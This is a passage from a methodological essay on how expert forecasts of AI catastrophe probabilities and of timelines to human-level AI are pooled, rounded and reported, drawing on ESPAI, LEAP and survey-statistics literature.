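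A second reason to doubt the levels is that the experts judged each risk separately, so the procedure did not make them consider the combined probability their answers implied. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, which few experts are likely to believe. The risks do overlap, since one AI-enabled attack during an arms race could count under three headings, and with enough overlap the total could be little higher than the largest single figure.

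Experts in a Delphi study who see the group's summary often move towards it, some because they have learned something and some because they don't want to stand out. The final answers may therefore be closer together than the experts' independent opinions were, so a narrow spread in the third round is weaker evidence of agreement than the same spread in the first.

None of the figures in NDTV Profit's list is a multiple of 5, but the experts may still have given round numbers. The mean of many answers like 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% would typically be a figure like 16.6%, which would be unusual for a median.

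### Language models and the appearance of agreement

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers ESPAI's general extinction question. The median answer was 10.0% and the mean was 10.2%, so the choice between them hardly matters here.

The standard deviation of the models' answers was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of the researchers' 23.0. This comparison slightly understates the models' spread, because Kauk asked every model five times at each setting and used the average, whereas each researcher answered once. The consistency he reports between runs suggests that single answers would have had a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

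Models from after early March 2026 agreed even more closely than older ones, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points against 5.5. More expensive models gave higher probabilities, with a typical model's estimate rising from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimate but raised the upper end of the range that the models gave around it.

Kauk suspects that the models are repeating the same texts. If so, their 241 answers contain far less information than 241 independent opinions would, and the small standard deviation doesn't measure any error they share. If the models are partly repeating ESPAI, their 10% also can't be used to check ESPAI's 10%.

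Kauk did not study rounding. He asked for a number between 0 and 1 with as many decimal places as necessary, which allows answers such as 0.003 but doesn't prevent a model from writing 0.1 every time. Averaging five runs would also hide some round answers. For example, a model that answers 0.05 twice and 0.1 three times appears in the results as 8%. The individual replies are public, so one could count the models' round answers as well as the researchers'.

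## Pooling forecasts of dates

A forecast of a date needs a probability. A researcher who says "2045" could mean that human-level AI is more likely than not by then, or that it is nearly certain. ESPAI therefore asks each respondent for three points on a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that the event will have happened by each year. Pooling these curves raises all the problems of pooling single probabilities, and the analyst must also choose whether to average the probabilities or the years.

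### From three answers to a year

AI Impacts asks for these points in the two formats that gave such different dates for HLMI. Respondents give the number of years until the chance of the event reaches 10%, 50% and 90% in the fixed-probabilities format, and the chance that it happens within 10, 20 and 50 years in the fixed-years format. For HLMI the last period is 40 years instead of 50, which Grace and colleagues describe as a mistake from an earlier survey, kept for consistency.

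Grace and colleagues then fit a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs of a year and a probability. Its cumulative curve starts at 0% today and rises smoothly towards 100%. Two numbers determine the curve, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches into the future. The analyst picks the two numbers that minimise

(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²,

where t₁ to t₃ are the years, p₁ to p₃ are the probabilities, and F(t) is the height of the curve after t years. Suppose someone gives 5, 20 and 50 years for the three probabilities, which were the median answers for HLMI in 2023. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years fits these well. It reaches 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 years and 88% after 50.

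The last step is to take the mean of all the curves at each year:

pooled probability after t years = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.

The published date is the year in which the mean curve reaches 50%. In the 2023 survey, the mean curve for HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, based on 1,714 respondents.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls 2047 a "median estimate". That year is the midpoint of the averaged distribution, but readers will probably take the phrase to mean that half of the researchers named an earlier year and half a later one.

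A gamma curve can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data, found that when the curve can't fit all three, it tends to match two of them closely and miss the 10% or the 90% point badly. In one case a respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The squared error is small because the two figures differ by only about 10 percentage points, but the curve reduces the respondent's 10% chance of the milestone not happening by then to 0.02%. Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. When he replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass through all three points, the pooled result barely changed, apparently because most of the original fits were acceptable.

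The curves matter more when the published date lies beyond the years in the questionnaire. ESPAI's other milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the mean curve for FAOL reached 50% in 2116. Respondents with the fixed-years format gave probabilities only up to 2073, and on average they put the chance of FAOL by then at 24.7%, so their curves after 2073 were extrapolated. Adamczewski also tried several other families of curves, which changed the pooled result little, so the date doesn't seem to depend on the gamma in particular. But every such curve assumes that a person's probability keeps rising after the last year she considered.

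### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

Suppose one expert is certain that HLMI will arrive in 2030 and another is certain that it will arrive in 2130. If an analyst averages their probabilities that HLMI will have arrived by each year, the result is 0% before 2030, 50% from 2030 through 2129, and 100% from 2130. If the analyst instead averages the years they give for each probability, the result is 2080 at 10%, 50% and 90%, because each expert gives a single year for all three. The second method puts 100% probability on arrival in 2080, a year that both experts rule out.

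Averaging the probabilities is also called vertical averaging, and averaging the years is called horizontal averaging, after the direction of the averaging on a graph with years along the bottom. The two methods still differ when the experts are less certain. Suppose each expert has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 10 years, one centred on 2040 and the other on 2080. Both methods give a mean of 2060. Averaging the years leaves the standard deviation at 10 years, but averaging the probabilities raises it to √(10² + 20²), or about 22 years, because the result includes the disagreement between the experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty.

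Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that this holds generally. A quantile is the value, here a year, that a distribution reaches at a given probability. The two methods always produce distributions with the same mean, and averaging quantiles produces the narrower one. They also tested both methods on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Averaging quantiles did better, both where the averaged probabilities were overconfident and where they were underconfident.

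Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. Averaging quantiles gives narrower distributions, which are an improvement only if the true values still fall inside them often enough. Cooke tested whether they did in 49 expert studies. If the method were statistically accurate, two or three studies would fail a test at the 5% level by chance. Instead, 28 failed it, and 15 failed even at the 0.1% level.

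For ESPAI the mean of the years is unusable anyway. A probability can't exceed 100%, but a number of years has no upper limit, and a few enormous answers swamp the rest. Adamczewski lists these answers from the fixed-probabilities format in 2023, in years from the survey:

| Milestone and probability | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 | 41 |
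| HLMI, 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 | 1,310 |
| HLMI, 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 | 457,000 |
| FAOL, 10% | 10 | 40 | 100 | 508,000 |
| FAOL, 50% | 20 | 70 | 200 | 784,000 |
| FAOL, 90% | 35 | 100 | 500 | 1,010,000 |

The median researcher in this group gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 20 years, by 2043, whereas the mean of the group's dates would be the year 3333.

### Why the median is the same either way

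An analyst who uses medians hardly needs to choose between pooling the years at which experts reach a given probability and pooling their probabilities for a given year. Suppose three experts reach a 50% probability of HLMI in 2035, 2050 and 2090. The median year is 2050. In that year, the first expert's probability is above 50%, the second's is exactly 50%, and the third's is still below 50%, so the median probability is 50%. Both methods therefore give 50% in 2050.

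With an odd number of experts, the median probability for year t is at least p exactly when the median year for reaching p is t or earlier. An expert's cumulative curve never falls, so she gives at least probability p by year t exactly when her curve reaches p in year t or earlier. The same experts therefore meet both conditions, and because the number of experts is odd, each median meets its condition exactly when more than half of the experts do.

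With an even number of experts, the median is usually taken as the midpoint of the two middle answers, and the direction can matter again. The two experts who are certain of 2030 and 2130 are an extreme case, since the median of two answers is also their mean. In a large survey, the two middle answers are normally so close that the difference is negligible. Adamczewski thought the equivalence was probably a theorem but had no proof. Hora and colleagues had already shown that it holds under certain conditions in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013).

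They also give a reason to prefer the median to the mean of probabilities. If the experts are independent and each is well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, the median curve is better calibrated than the mean curve. Each expert's range is already wide enough to allow for her own errors, and averaging the probabilities produces an even wider range. But AI researchers share much of their information, and nobody knows whether their dates are well calibrated. If each of them is overconfident, the mean curve's extra width could be an advantage.

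### What changed in Adamczewski's reanalysis

In the 2023 data, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it. A minority of high probabilities raise the mean at early dates, and a minority of low probabilities lower it at distant dates. For HLMI within 10 years, for example, the fixed-years group had a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%. Median pooling therefore gives a later date than mean pooling for a 20% chance and an earlier date for an 80% chance, which makes the pooled forecast look more certain.

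Disagreement about FAOL is even greater. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the fitted curves give very low probabilities. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The mean then falls between the clusters, where there are relatively few people, and the median moves quickly from one cluster to the other as the cluster near 0% shrinks. By 2500 most people's curves are close to 100%, but enough are still low to keep the mean well below the median.

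He could not use the geometric mean of odds directly, because for nearly every year many fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. He therefore winsorized the probabilities, replacing extreme values with less extreme ones, before averaging the log odds. He tried several cut-offs and compared the curves informally. The result resembled the ordinary mean when he replaced probabilities below about 10% with 10% and those above about 90% with 90%.

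If three experts give a milestone probabilities of 0.1%, 5% and 50% by some year, the mean is 18.4% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.6%. Raising the 0.1% and the 5% to 10% brings the geometric mean of odds to 18.8%, almost the same as the original mean. So, for these data, taking the mean is roughly like treating 0.1% as 10%. Adamczewski considers this extreme, especially since half of the respondents answered questions about exactly the 10% and 90% points. It seems less strange to someone who thinks most very low probabilities are overconfident.

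His headline result combines several changes. The first two rows here use the earlier method of gamma curves and means, and the last uses his flexible curves and medians:

| Forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

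(His reconstruction puts the 50% date for FAOL in 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The shift from 2047 to 2073 reflects more than the replacement of the mean with the median. Adamczewski also gave FAOL answers, which are much later, the same total weight as HLMI answers. For HLMI alone, the median respondent reached 50% after 20 years in the fixed-probabilities format and after 40 years in the fixed-years format. At least half of each group had reached 50% by 2063, so the median curve for the two groups together must reach it by then. Therefore, at least 10 of the 26 years between 2047 and 2073 come from including FAOL.

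The case for merging the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is that the two milestones are nearly the same. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues can't explain why the dates differ by about 70 years. They mention that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and that the FAOL question comes after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Thinking through those jobs may make full automation seem further off.

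Publishing two dates also lets people choose between them. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven reported at least one of the dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the FAOL date. Merging the dates prevents this selection, but it produces a date for an event that nobody was asked about in those terms, and the result depends on giving the two questions equal weight.

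Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it mainly because it gives the same curve whether he pools the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability, and he calls the mean of probabilities a reasonable option. He is much more confident that analysts should show the range of answers. The middle half of his merged curves give probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Researchers may not realise how far apart their forecasts are. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much".

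### "Never" and other enormous answers

Some respondents in the fixed-probabilities format wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number. Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with 100 million years and found that the exact figure made no difference to their results.

This is because they average probabilities. Someone who expects a milestone in 100 million years gives it practically no chance by 2047 or 2116, and the same is true if the analyst writes 1 million years instead. If a person writes "never" only for the 90% point, the best-fitting gamma curve will usually stay close to her other two points and miss the 90% point by about 10 percentage points. Her curve then rises almost to 100%, although she meant that the event had more than a 10% chance of never happening.

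When the years are averaged, the value substituted for "never" determines the result. About 390 people gave FAOL dates in the fixed-probabilities format, assuming the two formats were split equally. Two answers of 100 million years would be enough to produce the mean of about 508,000 years for the 10% point, three would produce the 784,000 for the 50% point, and four the 1,010,000 for the 90% point. Replacing "never" with a billion years instead would make all three means about ten times as large. The mean of 1,310 years for a 50% chance of HLMI must have another source, since a single "never" among some 860 people would have raised it above 100,000. One answer of a million years would account for most of it.

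A median doesn't need a replacement value, provided that fewer than half of the respondents say "never".

In the fixed-years format, a person who thinks a milestone will never happen and a person who expects it in 200 years both answer 0% three times. At least 15% of respondents given this format gave FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years, and the analyst can't tell which of them meant "never".

If 10% of respondents give an event no chance at all, the mean probability can never exceed 90%, and it reaches 50% only when the other respondents average 55.6%. This helps to explain why the mean curve for FAOL does not reach 80% until 2843. A substantial minority of researchers have curves that stay low for centuries, so the rest have to be nearly certain before the mean reaches that level.

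Some people wrote a calendar year, such as 2033, where the question asked for a number of years. Grace and colleagues subtracted 2023 from any answer between 2000 and 3000, which turns 2033 into 10. The correction is sensible, though it would also change an intended answer of 2,500 years to 477. Another 196 people gave probabilities that fell over time, such as a 40% chance within 10 years and 30% within 20. A cumulative probability cannot fall, so Grace and colleagues removed those answers. Some of these respondents may have given the probability for each separate period instead of the running total.

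### Rounding to 5, 20, 50 and 100 years

The year answers in Adamczewski's table are at least as round as the percentages in ESPAI's risk questions. The medians for HLMI are 5, 20 and 50 years. Of the 18 percentiles and medians in the table, 13 are prominent numbers such as 20 and 50, and the others are 7, 15, 35, 40 and 70. Like the quartiles of the risk answers, these figures are only indirect evidence of heaping.

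The questionnaire encourages rounding. The fixed-probabilities format gives respondents probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asks for years, while the fixed-years format gives them 10, 20 and either 40 or 50 years and asks for probabilities. In the fixed-years format, AI Impacts has already chosen round years, so respondents can round only the probabilities. The median answers for HLMI in that format were 10%, 30% and 50%. Using both formats therefore mixes people who rounded years with people who rounded percentages.

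When the analyst averages curves, rounding matters most for people whose dates are near the pooled date. For curves with the same shape as the gamma curve fitted to 5, 20 and 50 years, rounding a 50% date from 15 years up to 20 lowers a respondent's probability of HLMI by 2047 from about 71% to 58%. Rounding from 100 years up to 200 lowers it only from about 10% to 4%, even though the answer changes by 20 times as many years. If a tenth of the respondents rounded 15 up to 20, the pooled probability for 2047 would fall by 1.3 percentage points.

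The steeper the mean curve, the less this moves the 50% date. For HLMI, the curve gains about 1.9 points a year between 2031 and 2047 and about 0.5 points a year between 2047 and 2110, so a fall of 1.3 points delays the 50% date by roughly one to three years. The mean curve for FAOL is much flatter. It gains about 0.5 points a year in the six decades before its 50% date and 0.04 points a year in the seven centuries after, so even a small change in opinion or rounding can move that date by decades.

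The shape of the forecast curve also affects comparisons between surveys. From 2022 to 2023, the 50% date moved 48 years earlier for FAOL and 13 years earlier for HLMI, but only one year earlier on average for 32 narrower tasks, most of which researchers expected within a decade. Much of the difference could come from FAOL's flatter curve, on which the same change in probability moves the date by more years.

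Round numbers of years have another effect, because the survey year changes while the round number stays the same. A researcher who answers "20 years" in 2023 is forecasting 2043. If she gives the same answer in 2024, her forecast has moved to 2044, although she may not have changed her mind about anything. Suppose a whole group firmly expects HLMI in 2043 and rounds the remaining time to the nearest 5 years:

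| Survey year | Actual time remaining | Answer | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 years | 20 years | 2043 |
| 2024 | 19 years | 20 years | 2044 |
| 2025 | 18 years | 20 years | 2045 |
| 2026 | 17 years | 15 years | 2041 |
| 2027 | 16 years | 15 years | 2042 |
| 2028 | 15 years | 15 years | 2043 |

The group's reported date moves two years later, then four years earlier, then later again, while its real forecast stays at 2043. Actual respondents disagree and don't all switch from 20 to 15 in the same year, which smooths the pattern in a mean of curves, but it could still appear in a median. Repeating an answer in the fixed-years format has a similar effect, since 30% "within 20 years" refers to a later year in each survey.

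### The dates from 2016 to 2026

The four surveys give these dates for a 50% chance, all from the mean of the fitted curves:

| Survey | HLMI | Years ahead | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | More than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio. Grace and colleagues now give 2060 for the 2022 survey, after small changes to their code and data cleaning.

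Between 2016 and 2022, researchers shortened their estimates of the time until HLMI by about eight years, so the forecast date hardly changed. Had they repeated their earlier numbers of years, the date would have moved from 2061 to 2067. The shift to 2047 in the 2023 survey is too large for rounding habits to explain, and it also appears within each question format. Even respondents with the fixed-years format, who tend to give later dates, put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

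The further five-year move in 2024 is harder to interpret because the response rate fell and nobody seems to have published the results for each format. The gap between the milestones was still 56 years. The 2024 answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026.

More recent dates come from LEAP, whose panel answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates are conditional on more than half of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave this condition an 80% chance of being met.

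This way of asking lets a panelist who doubts that AGI will ever arrive say so in the first answer and still give a date for the case in which it does. But a reader who sees only "2050" will think AGI is closer than the experts do. Multiplying the median 80% chance that AGI ever arrives by the 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between these points gives about 2057 or 2058. This conversion is rough because the median probability and the median year may come from different people.

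The superforecasters' 2047 also isn't comparable to ESPAI's 2047 from 2023, because the definitions and pooling methods differ. LEAP's definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. ESPAI's HLMI includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. ESPAI's date comes from a mean of curves with no cut-off at 2100, while LEAP's is the median panelist's.

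LEAP asks for a calendar year, so an expert who writes 2050 every year is forecasting a shorter wait each time. If the question asked for the number of years remaining, an expert who kept writing "20 years" would be moving the date back. The experts' median was 2050 for AGI and 2030 for the first AI model to succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The superforecasters' medians were 2047 and 2028. Two medians per group are too few to show that the experts round more, but 2030 and 2050 are where one would expect calendar-year answers to heap.

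## Asking, correcting and reporting better

A survey team can deal with rounding when it writes the questionnaire, analyses the answers or publishes the results. Changing the questionnaire can help the most, because only the respondent knows whether her 5% means exactly 5%, roughly 5% or anything below 10%.

### Asking what the number means

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, added follow-up questions to the 2016 round of the Health and Retirement Study. People without dementia first gave the percent chance that they would develop it. The interviewer then asked whether their answer was exact or whether they had rounded or approximated. Those who had rounded could answer again with an unrounded number or a range. The table shows the percentage of the 1,255 respondents who gave each kind of answer, omitting the few whose replies fit none of them.

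| First answer | Called it exact | Had rounded a precise number | Gave a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 34.8 | 14.3 | 46.5 |
| 0% | 73.3 | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| 50% | 27.9 | 23.6 | 47.6 |

Nearly half the respondents had only a range in mind, typically 20 percentage points wide. People who first said 50% were hardly more likely than the rest to give a range, and their ranges were no wider, which is evidence against reading most 50s as "no idea".

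Some people who called their answer exact may have meant only that they were sticking to it, though. About a third of them had said 0%, while medical studies put the lifetime risk between 14% and 37%. The interviewer's examples may also have influenced the ranges people gave. The examples were "less than 20 percent", "between 30 and 40 percent" and "greater than 80 percent", which are 20, 10 and 20 points wide, and more than 60% of the ranges were 10 or 20 points wide. A survey about extinction would need examples much lower on the scale, and those could influence the answers too.

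Some people must have reconsidered their answers during the follow-up, because 31% of the 442 who gave a number and then a range gave a range that didn't contain their number. Among those who replaced a rounded number with a precise one, people whose second answer was close to 0% had first given between 10% and 20% on average. Giustinelli and colleagues treat the second answer as the true belief and conclude that first answers overstate small probabilities. But the same pattern would appear if both answers contained random error. People whose second answer was unusually low or high would then tend to have a less extreme first answer, and this happened at both ends of the scale.

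This would add one or two questions to ESPAI. AI Impacts could ask them only about extinction, and of a random half of the respondents, to check whether they affect answers to the rest of the questionnaire. Ranges would probably be common, since more educated people in the dementia survey rounded less but were more likely to give a range. It might also help to have respondents assume an answer to part of what they are uncertain about. *Precise or imprecise probabilities?* (Giustinelli 2022), a later version of the study, reports that rounding and ranges became much less common in answers about long-term care when people could suppose that they knew whether they would develop dementia. ESPAI does something similar in its question about long-run outcomes by telling respondents to assume that HLMI will exist.

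Bruine de Bruin and Carman used a different follow-up, which can identify people who have no idea of the chances. Those who had answered 50% were more likely than others to say that they had no idea or that no one could know. People who chose these explanations also gave probabilities that fitted their reported health less well. This is compatible with the dementia results, because someone who says "fifty-fifty, nobody knows" has not rounded and may well call the answer exact.

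A "don't know" button beside the answer box would be simpler, but the analyst would lose the number. Suppose a tenth of the 1,321 researchers in 2023 answered 50% because they had no idea. If they had pressed the button instead, the mean would have dropped from 16.2% to 12.4%. Leaving these people out assumes that their views, if they had any, would resemble everyone else's. If they give a number first and explain it afterwards, the analyst can publish the mean with and without them. It would be rash to discard every answer labelled "No one can know", because an AI researcher could sensibly say that about extinction even after thinking hard about her estimate.

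Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking not only for the probability of a catastrophe but also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The two strengths need not add up to 100%, and the remainder represents ignorance. Lohn gives the example of someone who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. She knows that at least one side has a star and at most four do, and might put the probability of rolling a star at 1 in 3, based on the sides she has seen.

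If C is the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and N is the strength of the evidence against it, the probability is C/(C + N). A probability of 25% could come from an expert who answers 25% and 75%, or from one who answers 0.1% and 0.3% and admits to knowing almost nothing, and a policymaker would want to know which. But the formula is very sensitive to rounding when both numbers are small. If the second expert rounded both answers up to 1%, her implied probability would rise from 25% to 50%.

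These answers are also harder to pool. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Their combined certainty is 32% if the rest of each expert's judgement is ignorance, but 3% or 4%, depending on the pooling rule, if the rest is certainty of safety. The questions seem more useful for finding out what experts mean than for producing a group figure.

### Better scales and structured discussion

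Honda and colleagues found that scales reduce rounding, but their experiments didn't show whether the finer answers contain more information or just replace round numbers with arbitrary ones. Some evidence comes from Bruine de Bruin and Carman, who randomly assigned 5,366 Dutch people to type a percentage, mark a position on a line, or mark the line and then refine the answer under a magnifier that covered half a point on either side. The questions were about health risks such as catching flu. Both scales produced fewer answers of 0%, 50% and 100% than typing did, especially among people who were weak with numbers. The extra digits weren't just noise, because answers in all three formats were related to people's health and behaviour, and where the formats differed, the relationship was slightly stronger for the scales. Respondents rated the survey highest when it used the plain line.

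Critics of Woloshin and colleagues' magnifying scale argued that it drew answers towards the bottom. A two-step version avoids this by showing an ordinary line first and enlarging the bottom only for people who mark that part. According to Bruine de Bruin and Carman, a 2011 study found that this reduced the number of 0% answers and improved predictions of people's attitudes and reported behaviour. But the Dutch scales recorded only two decimals, so the smallest answer above zero was 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. Someone who believed the chance was 1 in a million would still have had to answer either zero or a figure at least 100 times too high.

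A logarithmic scale leaves room for very small probabilities, because each step along it multiplies the probability by ten. But a respondent with no idea who clicks in the middle of a scale from 1 in a million to 100% gives an answer of 0.1%, instead of the 50% that a linear scale would record. Respondents could also favour printed marks at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, although few of Honda and colleagues' participants chose the labelled positions. A survey team could measure the effect of the scale by giving half the respondents one that starts at 1 in 10,000 and the other half one that starts at 1 in a million. If the second group's median were lower, the scale would be influencing the answers, as the list of rare events probably did in the "1 in X" questionnaire.

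The IDEA protocol goes much further than a new answer box. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use it to estimate how much language models help criminals and other attackers. They break an attack into steps and ask about each one:

1. Each expert studies the material alone, gives a first estimate and writes down the reasons for it.
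2. A facilitator pools the first estimates by the median, to limit the effect of outliers, and leads a discussion of the largest disagreements.
3. Each expert gives a second estimate. They don't have to agree, or to change their minds.
4. The analyst combines the second estimates.

For every estimate, the experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the two extremes. This is meant to reduce overconfidence, which can be severe. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* mentions studies in which people gave ranges they were supposed to be 95% sure of, and as few as 65% contained the true value.

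The IDEA protocol is a compromise between keeping experts apart and making them agree. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* describes the drawbacks of seeking agreement: junior experts defer to senior ones, forceful people dominate, and the group can become overconfident. Experts who never meet avoid these problems but can't learn from one another. With IDEA, they can hear each other's arguments and still answer separately.

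Murray and colleagues use the median between rounds but, in effect, the mean of the experts' probabilities for their final result. Their computer simulation picks an expert at random for each run, with equal chances, and draws all the estimates in that run from that expert's answers. This method also keeps each person's answers together, which Froolow's simulation of AI risk did not do.

None of this stops people from rounding. In one check, Murray and colleagues altered three of their own twelve probability estimates and sent the set to a cybersecurity expert, warning him that some values might be false. He objected to all three. The original best guesses were 50%, 70% and 90%, and the one full replacement he proposed was 60%, with a range from 40% to 80%. The ranges at least show how rough such numbers are. (When the team uses language models as substitute experts, its instructions include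 "Don't just use round increments", which may produce finer digits but can't supply the knowledge behind them.)

The check is mildly reassuring about the review of the estimates, but it involved one expert and provides little evidence on whether discussion makes forecasts more accurate. A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the relevant field. The protocol therefore takes too much work to use with 1,500 researchers, but a survey team could try it on a few dozen of them and see how far their answers move.

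### Correcting answers already collected

For surveys that are already finished, the most cautious correction is to replace each answer with a range. If person i's belief lies between aᵢ and bᵢ, then

(a₁ + … + aₙ)/n ≤ mean belief ≤ (b₁ + … + bₙ)/n.

The nine engineers put the chance of a dam failure at 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 30% and 70%. Suppose 1% stands for 0.5–1.5%, 2% for 1.5–3.5%, 5% for 3.5–7.5% and 10% for 7.5–15%, and the two largest answers could be off by 5 points either way. The mean belief then lies between 12.8% and 18.2%, and the median between 3.5% and 7.5%. These are worst cases, since the mean is 12.8% only if all nine engineers rounded up as far as these ranges allow.

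People's own ranges can be much wider. In the dementia survey, the ranges people gave ran from 15.6% to 45.8% on average. When the people who gave precise numbers are included, the mean for the whole sample lies between about 22% and 37%. This is less precise than a single percentage, but it doesn't require guessing where in the range each person's belief lies.

An analyst who is willing to make such guesses can narrow the result with a coarse-data model, which describes both the true values and how people round them. In 1990 the statisticians Daniel Heitjan and Donald Rubin applied one to the reported ages of Tanzanian children, which tended to heap at convenient numbers of months. They used each child's sex and body measurements as clues to the true age, drew several plausible ages for every child, and repeated their analysis with each set of ages. The differences between the results showed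 how much the heaping mattered.

The same approach works for probabilities, at least in principle. Suppose 60% of a group round to the nearest 5% and 40% to the nearest 1%, whatever they believe, and a fifth of the group have beliefs spread evenly from 2.5% to 7.5%. The coarse rounders in that fifth, who are 12% of the whole group, all answer 5%. The rest of that fifth split evenly among 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%, so each of those answers gets another 1.6% of the group. An analyst who sees 13.6% of answers at 5% and only 1.6% at each neighbouring number can infer that about 88% of the people who answered 5% were rounding coarsely.

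The economist Carola Binder used this reasoning in 2017 to measure uncertainty about inflation. Her method assumes that consumers who are fairly sure of their forecast give a whole percentage, while very uncertain ones give a multiple of 5. An answer of 3% must then come from the first type, but an answer of 5% has some probability of coming from either. Her measure, which goes back to 1978, rises in bad economic times and is lower among graduates and people who own shares. More uncertain consumers were also more reluctant to buy cars and homes, so the round answers seem to reflect real uncertainty.

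The answers to the follow-up questions about dementia partly support Binder's assumption. Of the roughly 620 people who admitted to rounding and then answered again, about 71% gave a range and the other 29% gave a precise number. An index based on rounding would therefore misclassify some people, and AI researchers who round because they are in a hurry could look more uncertain than they are. A child's height can be used to estimate her age, but AI surveys have no outside measurement that indicates whether a researcher who writes 5% believes 4% or 7%. The model would have to rely on her other answers, which are probably rounded as well.

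The interpolated median is far simpler, and it prevents the jumps that make the ordinary median so unstable. It treats the people who gave a round answer as if their beliefs were spread evenly over a range, and finds the point in the range that half the group lie below:

interpolated median = L + w × (0.5 − F)/f

Here L is the bottom of the range and w is its width. F is the share of people below the range, and f is the share inside it.

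In the invented survey whose ordinary median jumped from 5% to 10%, 35% of people answered below 5% in the first year, 16.5% answered 5% and the rest answered 10% or more. If an answer of 5% stands for anything from 3% to 7.5%, the interpolated median is 3 + 4.5 × 0.15/0.165, or 7.1%. A year later, 34% answered below 5% and 15% answered 5%. If another 20% answered exactly 10%, standing for anything from 7.5% to 15%, the halfway point is just inside this second range and the interpolated median is 7.5 + 7.5 × 0.01/0.20, or 7.9%. With 1,321 people in each survey, the standard error of the difference between the interpolated medians is about 0.6 percentage points, so a rise of 0.8 points could easily be chance.

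The result depends on the ranges, which the analyst has to choose:

| Range for 5% | Range for 10% | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–7.5% | 7.5–15% | 7.1% | 7.9% |
| 2.5–7.5% | 7.5–12.5% | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| 3–6% | 6–15% | 5.7% | 6.5% |

The estimates depend most on the boundary between beliefs that people round to 5% and those they round to 10%. If people who believe 6.5% tend to write 10% rather than 5%, both estimates are more than a percentage point lower. The change from one year to the next is nearly the same, so the method is better suited to tracking changes in opinion than to estimating its level.

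Grace and colleagues' published shares allow a rough test of interpolation on ESPAI's worst long-run outcome, for which the mean fell by about a third from 2022 to 2023 while the ordinary median did not change. For 2023, with 42.2% of the answers below 5% and 19.8% from 5% up to 10%, the interpolated median is 4.8%. For 2022 they report only that 52% answered below 10%, but if between 15% and 25% were in the heap at 5%, the interpolated median was about 7%, and so fell by roughly as much as the mean. Interpolation can't correct answers of 50% that mean "don't know", however, because it assumes that each respondent's belief is close to the answer given.

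### Publishing the results

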